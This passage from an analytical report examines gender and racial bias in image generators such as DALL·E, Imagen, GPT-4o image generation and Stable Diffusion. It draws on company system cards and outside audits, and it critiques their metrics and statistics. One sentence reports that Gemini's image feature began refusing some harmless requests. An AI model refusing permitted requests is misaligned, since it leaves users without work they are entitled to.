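A picture with an 80% probability of coming from the unfiltered dataset gets a weight of 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4. OpenAI deliberately kept the classifier that estimates this probability simple, because a more powerful one might have learned the filter's exact rule instead of the broad kinds of picture the filter had made less common.

With the new weights, the frequencies of both words were within 1% of their original levels, and the filtered GLIDE model behaved much more like the unfiltered one. The new weights corrected only the bias the filter had added. The unfiltered model had also favoured male chief executives, and OpenAI considered the biases in the original data beyond the scope of the work.

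For its next model, OpenAI loosened its general filters for sexual and violent pictures and combined them with stricter ones for narrower categories such as graphic sexual content, according to the *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023). This kept more pictures of women in the training data, which reduced the need for reweighting.

### Words added to prompts

In July 2022, OpenAI began adjusting how DALL·E 2 handled under-specified prompts such as "firefighter". OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* reports one result, that users were 12 times more likely after the change to say the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds. At most about 8% of users can have said so before the change, and the increase could have been from 8% to 96% or from 1% to 12%.

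OpenAI wanted the pictures to reflect the diversity of the world's population. For firefighters, this differs from reflecting the workforce, since about half the world's people are women but far fewer of its firefighters are. The company didn't explain how the adjustment worked. According to a report summarised in the AI Incident Database, researchers noticed that the system appeared to add words such as "black" and "female" to prompts without telling users. If so, OpenAI had changed only the prompts and left the underlying model as skewed as before.

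With DALL·E 3, OpenAI made such rewriting an open part of the product. ChatGPT turned a short request into a detailed prompt, which could specify people's appearance. Before release, OpenAI analysed more than 100,000 requests from early users and found that the people in the pictures mostly looked white, young and female. It then adjusted ChatGPT's instructions so that the prompts described more varied people.

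OpenAI compared the original and tuned instructions, each with and without a second language model that rewrote the prompt again. The table gives the scores on OpenAI's test.

| Second rewriting | Original instructions | Tuned instructions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8 | 64.0 (released version) |
| By GPT-4 | 71.6 | 75.3 |
| By a specially trained GPT-3.5 | 71.1 | 77.1 |

The best version improved on the starting point by 16.3 points, but the released version improved on it by only 3.2. OpenAI chose the released version because of trade-offs in speed, performance and user experience. The card discloses this choice, and few others show that a company had a more effective remedy and decided against using it.

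The scores combine several tasks that capture OpenAI's "idealized behavior", and the company warns that they are meaningful only in relation to each other. The demographic tests examined the prompts after ChatGPT had rewritten them, checking whether it added a race or gender where it should and which ones it chose. A prompt for a female scientist could therefore get full marks even if DALL·E 3 then drew her as someone's assistant.

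Rewriting prompts introduced new mistakes. In one of OpenAI's examples, the rewrite of a request for tiny potato kings ruling a land of potatoes added a Filipino man and a young white woman to the potato citizens. In another, describing a guitarist as "Asian" also changed the apparent ethnicity of the violinist beside him. Pictures of blind and deaf people commonly showed them with covered eyes or ears, a stereotype that adding a race or gender would not remove. OpenAI acknowledges that bias remained with and without its safeguards, citing Steed and Caliskan's paper among others.

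### The suspension of Gemini's pictures of people

In February 2024, Google stopped its Gemini app from generating pictures of people, about three weeks after introducing the feature. When users asked for German soldiers from 1943 or the founding fathers of the United States, some of the pictures showed Black or Asian people. Prabhakar Raghavan, the Google executive responsible, explained in a blog post that the company had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had failed to account for prompts where a range was clearly inappropriate. The model had also started refusing some harmless requests.

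Raghavan promised extensive testing before the feature returned but did not say what testing Google had already done. A short list of prompts about historical groups whose race and sex are known would probably have exposed the problem. The standard test could not have exposed it, because it uses under-specified prompts such as "a doctor" and gives higher scores for variety. A system that adds women and people of several races to every picture would do very well on that prompt but badly on "the founding fathers".

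A pre-release test therefore needs both kinds of prompt, with a different expected result for each. It should also count refusals, because a model that refuses to draw certain groups can still get a good score if testers discard prompts that produce no picture.

### Google's results for Imagen 3

In August 2024, Google began letting Gemini generate pictures of people again, using a new model, Imagen 3. Google DeepMind's paper *Imagen 3* (2024) compares the model with Imagen 2 in two sets of tests. The developers ran the first set while building the model, using general prompts that asked for people. A separate team ran the second, generating 100 pictures for each of 140 professions. Google had kept these prompts out of training, so the developers had less chance to tune the model to the test. Classifiers labelled apparent gender, age and skin tone.

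| Prompts | Measure | Imagen 2 (%) | Imagen 3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | People who looked female | 32.7 | 37.5 |
| General | Prompts that produced only one gender | 50.0 | 15.5 |
| General | Prompts that produced only one range of skin tones | 25.9 | 19.7 |
| General | Prompts that produced only one age group | 36.2 | 25.9 |
| Professions | People who looked female | 30 | 36 |
| Professions | The three lightest of ten skin tones | 71 | 59 |
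| Professions | The two darkest skin tones | 0 | 0.3 |
| Professions | Women who looked under 35 | 94 | 86 |
| Professions | Men who looked under 35 | 64 | 60 |

The share of women rose by only about five points on the general prompts, but the share of prompts that produced a single gender fell by more than two thirds. Google reported both figures because prompts that skew toward men can offset prompts that skew toward women in the overall share, as they largely did for Karlo in the 2022 tests.

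Imagen 3 still made 86% of the women in professional roles look under 35, compared with 60% of the men, a difference that counting women alone would miss. The report doesn't break down skin tone by gender, so readers can't tell whether the few people with the darkest skin included any women.

Google also looked for pictures that didn't match a group the prompt named or implied, such as a historical group, which is the kind of test the Gemini episode called for. Google concluded that the model behaved as users would expect, but the report doesn't give the number of prompts or failures. Imagen 3 did better than Imagen 2 on the general and profession tests, but Google published no limit that it had to meet. A council at Google DeepMind reviewed such results before launch, but outsiders can't tell what would have led it to refuse approval.

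### OpenAI's figures for 4o image generation

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) accompanied the image generator that replaced DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT that March. OpenAI tested the generator with prompts for one person, such as "a happy person" or "a doctor", and for groups, such as three construction workers. It ran each prompt 20 times. The addendum's table gives the percentage of people in each category.

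| Category | DALL·E 3, one person | 4o, one person | DALL·E 3, groups | 4o, groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 86 | 79 | 61 | 56 |
| Female | 14 | 21 | 35 | 44 |
| White | 90 | 67 | 81 | 64 |
| Black | 0 | 19 | 3 | 21 |
| East Asian | 7 | 2 | 13 | 4 |
| Indian | 0 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Latino | 1 | 5 | 2 | 6 |
| Middle Eastern | 2 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Southeast Asian | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Light skin | 90 | 59 | 88 | 62 |
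| Medium skin | 10 | 29 | 9 | 24 |
| Dark skin | 0 | 12 | 3 | 15 |
| Very dark skin | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the changes increased variety, but the share of East Asian people fell by more than two thirds, and neither model produced a measurable share of Southeast Asian people or people with very dark skin. The gender results for DALL·E 3's groups also contain a small error or omission. They add up to 96%, although OpenAI says it adjusted all the figures to add up to 100%.

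The 86% result for men is surprising because OpenAI said in 2023 that DALL·E 3 tended to draw women. The prompts probably explain much of the difference. The earlier finding came mainly from early users' requests, which may often have specified women, while the later test left gender unspecified. OpenAI also changed its instructions for rewriting prompts between the two.

OpenAI considered the percentages less useful than two other measures. One is the share of prompts with mixed results, meaning that at least one of the 20 pictures differed from the most common category. The other is entropy, which in OpenAI's version runs from 0, when everyone is in one category, to 1, when all categories are equally common. The usual way to calculate it is:

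normalised entropy = −Σ *pᵢ* log *pᵢ* ÷ log *k*

Here *pᵢ* is the share in each category and *k* is the number of categories. Nine men and one woman give an entropy of about 0.47.

| Measure | DALL·E 3, one person | 4o, one person | DALL·E 3, groups | 4o, groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender: entropy | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| Gender: prompts with mixed results | 35% | 46% | 95% | 100% |
| Race: entropy | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
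| Race: prompts with mixed results | 52% | 85% | 80% | 100% |
| Skin tone: entropy | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.61 |
| Skin tone: prompts with mixed results | 61% | 96% | 89% | 100% |

OpenAI concluded that the new model was less biased on all its metrics. Entropy did rise in every case, but it would be the same if the shares of Black and East Asian people were swapped, so it can't show that one group has become rarer while another has become more common.

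### What the entropy figures imply

OpenAI reports an entropy of 0.27 for its gender results for individuals, but the split of 79% men and 21% women has an entropy of about 0.74. OpenAI probably calculated the entropy for each prompt and then averaged the results, though the card doesn't explain the calculation. If so, most prompts produced nearly all men or nearly all women.

An invented set of ten prompts, with 20 pictures each, shows how the figures can fit together.

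| Number of prompts | Men per prompt | Women per prompt | Entropy of each prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| 4 | 18 | 2 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 6 | 14 | 0.88 |

These prompts produce 158 men and 42 women (exactly 79% and 21%). The average entropy is 0.28 and half the prompts have mixed results, close to OpenAI's 0.27 and 46%. But nine of the ten prompts produce at least 90% one gender, so someone who asked for a picture of a particular occupation would rarely see anything like the overall split.

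For race, the combined percentages give an entropy of about 0.53, compared with the reported 0.36. This gap is smaller than the one for gender, which suggests that the model tended to draw white people across many prompts, while gender depended more on the prompt.

The share of prompts with mixed results can also make a model look more balanced than it is. Suppose every prompt gave a 97% chance of a man. The probability that 20 pictures would include at least one woman is:

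1 − 0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.46

So 46% of prompts would count as mixed, the same as OpenAI's result, even though every prompt was heavily skewed. The real model can't have worked this way, since 21% of the people it drew were women, but the example shows that a prompt needs little variety to count as mixed. The share of mixed prompts would also rise with the number of pictures, from 11% with four per prompt to 95% with 100. Group prompts are more likely to count as mixed because each picture shows several people. If each of the 20 pictures showed three people, about 84% of prompts would be mixed.

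Google's and OpenAI's results aren't comparable because the companies used different prompts and Google didn't state how many pictures it generated per prompt. In Google's test, 15.5% of Imagen 3's general prompts produced a single gender, which implies that 84.5% were mixed, compared with 46% for 4o. To make such figures comparable, developers would need to publish their prompts and the counts for each one.

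### Prompts with a fixed answer

OpenAI also tested prompts for which variety would be a mistake, such as "the founding fathers". The people's attributes matched what OpenAI expected in 92% of DALL·E 3's pictures and 97% of 4o's. The variety measures also improved, so 4o wasn't simply adding different people everywhere, as Gemini had appeared to do.

OpenAI considered the test nearly saturated, but users would still notice an error rate of 3%. If errors were equally likely in every picture, someone who requested four pictures would get at least one wrong about 11% of the time, down from 28% with DALL·E 3. The errors might instead be concentrated in a few prompts, which would be worse for people using those prompts but easier for OpenAI to fix.

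The test covers only cases where OpenAI thinks the answer is fixed. For another of its examples, "a stereotypical Indian person", the test checks whether the person looks Indian but not whether the rest of the picture is demeaning. If a user names a race or gender, OpenAI expects the model to comply, even when the result is historically inaccurate.

OpenAI says there is no single correct balance for open prompts, but it wants the model to show a range of people and eventually to adapt the pictures to the user's location. This is close to the standard of variety without exact proportions. Adapting to location would make testing harder, because results from one country could no longer represent the whole product.

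### Recent cards without demographic results

In 2025, OpenAI said that it would use entropy and the share of mixed results to measure its progress on gender. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), published in April, contains neither measure. It concentrates on pictures that break the company's rules. The standard version generated 3,112 images from prompts designed to produce such pictures, and 685 of the images broke a rule. The safeguards caught all but 27 of these.

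OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from later in 2026, reports similar tests in categories such as violence, hate and sexual content. One of the two new models, GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, showed users a rule-breaking picture for 1.09% of the prompts, compared with 1.64% for Images 2.0. OpenAI tested the differences for statistical significance and found that this one could be due to chance, and it warned that the automatic labels might contain errors. The bias section of the 2025 card had no such checks.

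These tests are applied to one picture at a time, so they can't detect a skew in who appears across many pictures. A picture of a white male chief executive breaks no rule, so a hundred of them would all pass. A test for hateful pictures might catch an insulting caricature, but it wouldn't show that a model never draws a female engineer unless someone asks for one.

Google's cards have changed in a similar way. According to Google DeepMind's *Imagen 4 Model Card* (2025), specialised teams evaluated representation before release, but the card gives no results. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025), *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026) and *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image* (2026) contain no demographic results either. The Flash-Lite card does compare the model with eight others in 13 categories, including editing pictures using a user's doodles.

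| Card | Date | Demographic results | Information about training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen 4 | May 2025 | Mentions tests, gives no figures | One sentence and a list of filtering steps |
| Gemini 3 Pro Image | November 2025 | None | Refers to the Gemini 3 Pro card |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Image | February 2026 | None | Refers to the Gemini 3 Flash card |
| ChatGPT Images 2.0 | April 2026 | None | None |
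| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image | June 2026 | None | Refers to the Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite card |
| ChatGPT Images 2.5 | 2026 | None | A paragraph on general sources and filtering |

The companies may have run tests without publishing the results. The Imagen 4 card is evidence that a company can test representation without publishing the figures, and Google DeepMind also prepares internal model cards before release. The table also omits a newer image model, Nano Banana 2.1, which Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists with a card dated October 2026. But the cards in the table don't show whether the 79% share of men in OpenAI's 2025 test has since fallen, or whether Google's later models still make professional women look younger than men.

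### What the cards disclose about training data

The cards give far less information about training data than a datasheet would. OpenAI stated only that DALL·E 3's captioned pictures came from publicly available and licensed sources. For Images 2.5, it lists "information that is publicly available on the internet", information obtained through partners, and material from users, trainers and researchers. This training data section opens with almost the same words as the one in OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card*, for a video generator. Because the description fits both products, it can't help anyone work out why one of them draws too few women.

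Google described the data for both Imagen 3 and Imagen 4 as "a large dataset comprising images, text, and associated annotations", which would fit almost any collection of captioned pictures. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash*, which covers a 2026 video model, similarly lists audio, video, images and text as training data, with captions at different levels of detail.

The Imagen documents are more informative about how Google prepared the data. Google removed unsafe pictures, duplicates and pictures made by AI, and used Gemini models to write additional captions. Comparisons of Stable Diffusion with its training data had been complicated by captions that mentioned gender unevenly. New captions could reduce this problem or introduce another, depending on when they mention gender, which Google doesn't describe. Google DeepMind also reviewed how the Imagen 3 data represented people, but didn't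 publish its findings.

Developers of downloadable models have sometimes been more specific. In the original model card for Stable Diffusion, the developers named LAION-2B-en as the training data and warned that the model often defaulted to white and Western culture. They gave no demographic counts, but the dataset was public, so Seshadri and colleagues could compare women's share of the training images with their share of the generated ones. Nobody outside OpenAI or Google can make this comparison for the models in the table.

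A company could publish useful counts without releasing its pictures. When OpenAI investigated its filters in 2022, counting selected words in hundreds of millions of captions took only a few minutes. A card could give the number of captions that mention female and male engineers, before and after filtering. Many captions don't mention gender, and outsiders couldn't check the totals. But even rough counts would help them judge whether a skew was already in the data or appeared later.

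## The reliability of the tests and the record of newer models, 2024–2026

Companies have published few demographic results for their newest image models, so the public record depends largely on outside tests. Different tests can give different figures for the same model. In OpenAI's own test of 4o image generation, 79% of the people pictured alone looked male. Contreras (2025), in *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models*, found 66.7% for GPT Image 1, the version of that generator that OpenAI offers to developers. Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, found about 70%. The three tests used different occupations, prompts and ways of labelling the pictures, so the results don't contradict one another. But a reader who compares two models using figures from different studies could easily rank them in the wrong order.

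### Mistakes in labelling people

Gupta and Brown sorted their pictures with DeepFace, a free program trained mainly on real photographs. One of the researchers checked 50 randomly chosen pictures by eye and agreed with the program on 48, or 96%. With a sample of 50, the long-run agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 87% to 99%. They acknowledge that the sample was small and that using a single reviewer is a weakness.

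The effect of labelling mistakes depends on their direction. If *m* is the true share of men, *a* the share of men the program labels as women, and *b* the share of women it labels as men, the tester will measure:

measured share of men = *m*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *m*)*b*

If *a* and *b* are both 4%, a model that draws 98% men appears to draw 94%, so equal error rates make an extreme skew look milder. If the program mislabels 10% of women and no men, a balanced model appears to draw 55% men. Mistakes of this size wouldn't change the conclusion about programmers, 97% to 100% of whom looked male in the Stable Diffusion pictures, but they could easily change a comparison between two models that differ by a few points. The 50 checked pictures came from several models, with too few from each to show whether DeepFace made more mistakes with one model's style than with another's.

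Race is harder to label. Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash label their pictures, and two members of the team labelled 300 of the same pictures. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

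On a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, the two team members scored 0.786 with each other and an average of 0.715 with Gemini. Two people would score about 0.79 if they agreed on 85% of pictures when chance alone would give 30%. The program therefore disagreed with people only somewhat more than they disagreed with each other. For the Hispanic category, a similar measure covering all three fell to 0.463. Most disagreements there were over whether someone was Hispanic or White. Better software wouldn't solve this problem, because Hispanic people can have any appearance.

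Sufian, Distante and colleagues (2025), in *T2IBias*, used human annotators instead of classifiers. Nine people from different backgrounds labelled 5,000 pictures from five downloadable models, and the majority decided each label. This reduces the influence of any one person or program. But the researchers left out pictures without a consensus label, which could make a model look more polarised than it is if the people in its pictures are often ambiguous.

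### Small changes in wording

Gupta and Brown wrote five neutral prompts for each occupation, such as "a headshot of a librarian" and "a person working as a librarian", and generated 20 pictures from each prompt. They calculated the standard deviation of the share of men across the five prompts. The average standard deviation rose from 9.6 percentage points in Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 13.3 in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, and it was higher for traditionally female occupations. They concluded that newer models were more sensitive to wording.

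Some of this variation is luck. With 20 pictures per prompt, the standard deviation from chance alone would be about 11 points if the model drew men half the time and 5 points if it drew them 95% of the time:

√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 20) ≈ 0.11 and √(0.95 × 0.05 ÷ 20) ≈ 0.05

The traditionally female occupations had shares closer to half, so they would look more sensitive to wording even if it made no difference. An average of 13.3 points is more than chance should produce, so wording seems to matter for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. The evidence for Stable Diffusion 1.5 is much weaker.

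Pictures of scientists show how much results can change when testers use both a different prompt and a different way of labelling people. In Gupta and Brown's test, at least 82% of the scientists from every model, including Stable Diffusion 1.5, looked male. Rahman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, got a nearly balanced result when they asked Stable Diffusion 1.5 for a lead scientist in a cutting-edge laboratory, wearing a lab coat and goggles. The longer prompt may have produced more women, but the goggles may also have made gender harder for CLIP to judge by hiding part of the face. Rahman and colleagues averaged CLIP's masculinity scores, which ran from 0 to 1, so a hundred faces that CLIP couldn't place would average 0.5, the same as 50 obvious men and 50 obvious women.

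### The guidance scale

Models like Stable Diffusion start from random noise and remove it in steps. At each step, the model predicts the noise twice, once with the user's prompt and once with an empty prompt. The software then exaggerates the difference between the two predictions:

guided prediction = empty + *w* × (prompted − empty)

The number *w* is the guidance scale, which users of downloadable models can set. At 1, the software uses the prompted prediction. Higher values produce pictures that match the prompt more closely but vary less. The default for Stable Diffusion 1.5 is 7.5.

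If pictures of engineers differ from pictures in general partly because they show more men, exaggerating the difference will add more men. An idealised model in which only gender affects how well a picture fits the prompt might draw men and women equally often with an empty prompt, and 60% men (odds of 1.5 to 1) with a prompt for an engineer at a scale of 1. At a scale of 2, the odds would become 1.5² to 1, or 69% men. At a scale of 5, they would be 1.5⁵ to 1, or 88% men.

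Real models don't follow this formula exactly, but the guidance scale affects who appears in their images. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, tested three models on 33 occupations at five guidance scales each. In FLUX.2, a downloadable model from the German company Black Forest Labs, the highest and lowest shares of women for an occupation differed by an average of 15.9 percentage points. Some of this gap is due to chance, because the highest and lowest of five samples would nearly always differ even if the scale had no effect.

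Raising the guidance scale favoured men more than women. Kim and colleagues compared a low scale with a high one for 25 occupations with US workforce data, using four prompts per occupation. In FLUX.2, the higher scale increased the share of men in 96.2% of cases where the real workforce is mostly male, but increased the share of women in only 39.6% of cases where it is mostly female.

The researchers attribute the imbalance to the model leaning towards women when the prompt is empty. A prompt for an occupation then pushes the picture away from women unless that occupation is even more strongly associated with them, and guidance exaggerates the push. The imbalance shrank when the researchers shifted the empty prompt towards men, which supports this explanation.

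Changing the guidance scale can also undo a correction for bias. Kim and colleagues applied two published methods for reducing gender bias to Stable Diffusion 1.5 at its default scale of 7.5. When they changed the scale, the share of women varied by an average of 13.2 percentage points with one method and 19.3 with the other. Their own method, StayFair, adjusts the empty prompt for each occupation and reduced these ranges to 7.6 and 9.4 points. A developer who tested the corrected model only at the default scale could have reported a fairer balance than many users would get.

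Testing every setting takes a lot of pictures, so Rahman and colleagues trained a small model to simulate the results. For each of three prompts, they generated 1,000 pictures at each of six scales and recorded CLIP's masculinity score at every step. The small model learned to predict how the score would develop at a given scale without generating a picture. It took 0.26 seconds per simulated picture, compared with 5.04 seconds for a real one. On eight scales it hadn't been trained on, the simulated scores differed from the real ones in 18 of 24 comparisons by no more than two samples of real scores might differ by chance.

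The method saves time only if auditors test the same prompt repeatedly. Preparing the simulation for one prompt took 6,000 real pictures, enough to test six scales directly with 1,000 pictures each.

Their audit does have a clear rule for passing, though Smith and colleagues found such rules to be rare. The rule sets a limit of 0.10 on the largest gap between the average score and 0.5 at any tested scale. The model passes if the whole confidence interval for that gap is within the limit and fails if the whole interval is above it. Otherwise the result is inconclusive.

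| Prompt | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | With StayFair |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | 0.367 to 0.468: fails | 0.162 to 0.263: fails |
| Librarian | 0.405 to 0.506: fails | 0.338 to 0.439: fails |
| Scientist | 0.068 to 0.168: inconclusive | 0.041 to 0.142: inconclusive |

These intervals include about 0.05 either way for chance but don't account for errors in the simulation. For the scientist prompt, the simulated and real scores differed by as much as 0.093 on average, so the true uncertainty is larger than the table shows. An error of the size seen for the lawyer and librarian prompts wouldn't reverse the failures on those prompts.

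### Stereotypes in objects

Counting faces can't reveal stereotypes in the rest of a picture. *When Cars Have Stereotypes* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2025) looked for stereotypes in pictures of objects without people. The researchers asked GPT Image 1, Google's Imagen 4 and SDXL (a 2023 version of Stable Diffusion) for cars, laptops, backpacks, cups and teddy bears. For each object, one prompt named only the object and eight others added a group, as in "car for women". Each model made 20 pictures per prompt, for a total of 2,700.

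OpenAI's GPT-4o then recorded eight details of each picture, such as a car's colour and body type. An author who hadn't designed the method checked 2,161 of these labels and agreed with 95.4%. For each detail, the researchers compared the plain pictures with those for each group using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the proportions are identical and rises as they differ.

Prompts for elderly people changed the objects most (0.328 on average) and prompts for middle-aged people changed them least (0.235). Choi and colleagues conclude that when a prompt just says "car" or "laptop", the models default to a design for middle-aged people. They also think the models default to designs for White people, but the evidence for this is thin because the scores for White and Asian people were nearly the same (0.261 and 0.268). Two small sets of pictures will differ somewhat by chance, even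 if the model treats both prompts alike. GPT Image 1's score of 0.175 for young adults' backpacks was well within what chance could produce.

The most uniform results are more convincing than the averages. All 20 of Imagen 4's cars for women were red, and all 20 for men were charcoal grey. GPT Image 1 made every teddy bear for Black people chocolate brown and every cup for elderly people a sippy cup. Someone who asks for "a car for women" is asking for some distinction, so a difference from a car requested without naming a group isn't necessarily a fault, but making all 20 cars red is one because it reduces a whole group to one supposed taste.

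SDXL had the lowest average score, 0.210, compared with 0.302 for GPT Image 1 and 0.350 for Imagen 4. But 112 of its 900 pictures showed people or several objects, which the instructions did not allow. If SDXL also tended to ignore the words "for women", its low score came from following prompts badly. A tester who ranked the models by this score alone would have put the model that was worst at following instructions first.

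### Occupations, places and surnames as proxies

Mucher and colleagues borrowed an idea from US discrimination law. Courts and agencies accept neutral facts that correlate with race as evidence of discrimination, such as a lender's refusal to lend in certain neighbourhoods. The researchers call these facts proxies and use three kinds of them to test image models:

1. Choose 50 occupations, 50 places and 50 surnames for which the US Census Bureau publishes racial data. The researchers picked ones that were especially common for each racial group.
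2. Put each into a prompt that doesn't mention race, such as "a person from Baltimore" or "a person with the last name Chen", and ask for a plain identity-card photograph.
3. Generate 100 pictures from each prompt.
4. Have Gemini label each person as White, Black, Asian, Hispanic or other.
5. Compare the proportions for each prompt with the census.
6. Measure skin colour, and compare embeddings to see how much the people in each group look alike.

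For the comparison with the census, they use total variation distance, where *p* is a group's share of the pictures and *q* its share in the census:

distance = ½ × Σ |*p* − *q*|

Suppose a city is 60% Black, 30% White and 10% Asian, and a model's pictures of its residents are 20% Black, 70% White and 10% Asian. The distance is ½ × (0.4 + 0.4 + 0), or 0.4, so 40% of the pictures would have to show someone from a different group to match the city.

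The researchers tested fast, cheap versions of three models. The table gives the average distance for each kind of proxy.

| Model | Places | Occupations | Surnames | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flux Schnell | 0.299 | 0.330 | 0.302 | 0.310 |
| Imagen 4 Fast | 0.325 | 0.313 | 0.299 | 0.312 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo | 0.412 | 0.420 | 0.523 | 0.452 |

Flux Schnell and Imagen 4 Fast are effectively tied, since a few mislabelled faces would reverse their order. Their similar totals also don't show how seriously Imagen 4 Fast underrepresented Black people. Gemini labelled only 172 of the model's roughly 15,000 pictures as Black, about 1%, although many of the places and surnames are disproportionately those of Black Americans. Whenever the census figure for Black people was above 5%, the model's figure was lower.

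Stable Diffusion came last on this measure because it drew too many Asian people and too few White and Hispanic people by US standards. It also produced the darkest and most varied skin tones, so a tester who cared mainly about variety could reasonably rank it first. On a lightness scale from 0 to 100, the people Gemini labelled as Black averaged 31.5 in Stable Diffusion's pictures, 48.0 in Flux Schnell's and 50.1 in Imagen 4 Fast's.

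Testing places and surnames as well as the usual occupations is useful because a model tuned on prompts for doctors and engineers might still draw too few Black people from Baltimore. The surname results also show that models respond to some names much more than others. All three models were within 0.1 of the census for "Schmidt", "Chen" and "Kim", which point to a particular national origin. They did worse with names such as "Charles", which many Black Americans have but which point less clearly to an origin.

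The method assumes that US census figures are a sensible reference for a prompt like "a person with the last name Kim", although the user may be in Seoul. It also assumes that a program can identify race from a face, which is least true for Hispanic people. The average distance depends on which proxies the tester picks, and a list with more names like Chen would have improved every model's score. Mucher and colleagues say they don't favour demographic accuracy as the goal, and they warn against using the distance on its own. The warning is sound, because a model could match the census perfectly while drawing every Black person with much the same face.

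They found some evidence of such uniformity. In all three models' images, people labelled as Black looked more like one another than people in other groups did. The effect seemed strongest among the darkest-skinned people Imagen 4 Fast generated, but there were only 40 of them.

### Four generations of Stable Diffusion

Gupta and Brown used the standard test to check whether newer models are fairer, and the answer depends on the measure. They chose ten traditionally male and ten traditionally female occupations and generated 100 pictures of each occupation with each of four generations of Stable Diffusion, 8,000 in all.

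| Measure | SD 1.5 | SD 2.1 | SDXL | SD 3 Medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of men (%) | 77.0 | 77.3 | 81.0 | 70.1 |
| Average distance from equal shares (points) | 28.9 | 31.5 | 32.5 | 29.1 |
| Women's share minus US workforce share (points) | −27.1 | −27.6 | −31.2 | −20.4 |
| The same, traditionally female occupations only | −41.1 | −39.8 | −45.9 | −26.0 |
| People labelled White (%) | 56.7 | 57.1 | 60.7 | 62.0 |

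From Stable Diffusion 1.5 to Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, the share of men in the pictures fell by 6.9 percentage points, and the gap between the pictures and the workforce narrowed by a similar amount. This is clear progress if the goal is to reflect the workforce, but not if the goal is equal numbers of men and women in every occupation, because the average distance from an equal split barely changed.

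The published figures show why. In traditionally male occupations, the share of men stayed about the same, at roughly 94% in the oldest model and 95% in the newest. In traditionally female occupations, it fell from about 60% to 45%. This raised the overall share of women, but an occupation that goes from 60% men to 40% is still ten points from equal shares.

The newest model therefore separates men's and women's jobs more sharply than the oldest. The difference in men's share between the two sets of occupations grew from about 34 percentage points to 50. The difference is about 61 points in the US workforce figures that Gupta and Brown used, so by this measure the pictures became both more realistic and more stereotyped.

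The share of men rose in some occupations and fell in others. Men made up 76–83% of the teachers in images from the three older models and 45% in images from Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. Among pilots, the share of men rose from 80–88% to 98%.

SDXL had the worst score on all three gender measures, which Gupta and Brown consider important because so many people still use it. But they ran every model at 512 × 512 pixels with a guidance scale of 7.5, while SDXL normally produces pictures at 1,024 × 1,024. The same settings don't suit every model equally, and the lower resolution may have affected SDXL's pictures or DeepFace's ability to analyze them. Repeating the tests at each model's usual settings would show whether SDXL still scores worst.

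The workforce comparison has weak points too. "Cleaner" could mean a janitor or a housekeeper, and about 29% of US janitors are women, compared with about 89% of housekeepers. Gupta and Brown used a figure of 46%. At most 20% of the cleaners in the models' images were women, which is below all three figures, but the size of the gap depends heavily on which one is used.

Gupta and Brown's comparison with GPT Image 1 is much weaker. It used one prompt for each of five occupations and 20 pictures per prompt, so the margin of error for most occupations is about 20 percentage points either way. They chose the five occupations that were most stereotyped in the Stable Diffusion results, which biases the comparison in GPT Image 1's favour. They report that 68.5% of the people in GPT Image 1's pictures were men, compared with 84.5% for the Stable Diffusion models. The 68.5% must be a mistake, because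 the figures for the five occupations add up to 70 men in 100 pictures. They call the comparison exploratory, and it should be treated as no more than that.

### Comparisons across many models

The results of a larger study seem more encouraging. In *Exploring Bias in Over 100 Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Vice, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) tested 103 downloadable models released between August 2022 and December 2024. They concluded that general-purpose models had become less biased over time, while models tuned for art and animation had become more biased.

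However, they measured how closely pictures matched their prompts, rather than gender stereotypes. They generated three pictures of each of 100 random objects and combined three scores. A model does worse when its pictures add things the prompt didn't mention or leave out things it did, when a classifier can't recognise the requested object, and when the same extra items keep appearing. Drawing an apple hanging from a tree therefore worsens a model's score, because nobody asked for the tree, but drawing only male doctors doesn't. An animation model that puts the same character in every picture does very badly, even if its users want that character. The study is evidence that general-purpose models became better at drawing what people ask for, which doesn't conflict with Gupta and Brown's findings about gender.

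Contreras compared 13 commercial models in July and August 2025, using the same 75 prompts for each. The prompts covered 25 stereotypically male professions, 25 stereotypically female ones and 25 others. Contreras works for Aymara, which sells the testing software used in the study and so has an interest in showing that such tests are needed.

| Professions | Men in US workforce (%) | Men in pictures (%) |
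|---|---|---|
| Stereotypically male | 81.1 | 93.0 |
| No strong stereotype | 49.8 | 68.3 |
| Stereotypically female | 17.0 | 22.5 |

The models exaggerated the share of men in all three groups, so the results show a general skew towards men as well as a stereotype about who does what. The overall share of men ranged from 46.7% for Runway's Gen-4 to 73.3% for Recraft V3. It was 52.0% for Imagen 4, which is useful to know because Google's model card gave no figure. With 75 pictures per model, each percentage has a margin of error of about 11 points, so the test can distinguish the highest shares from the lowest but can't rank models with similar shares.

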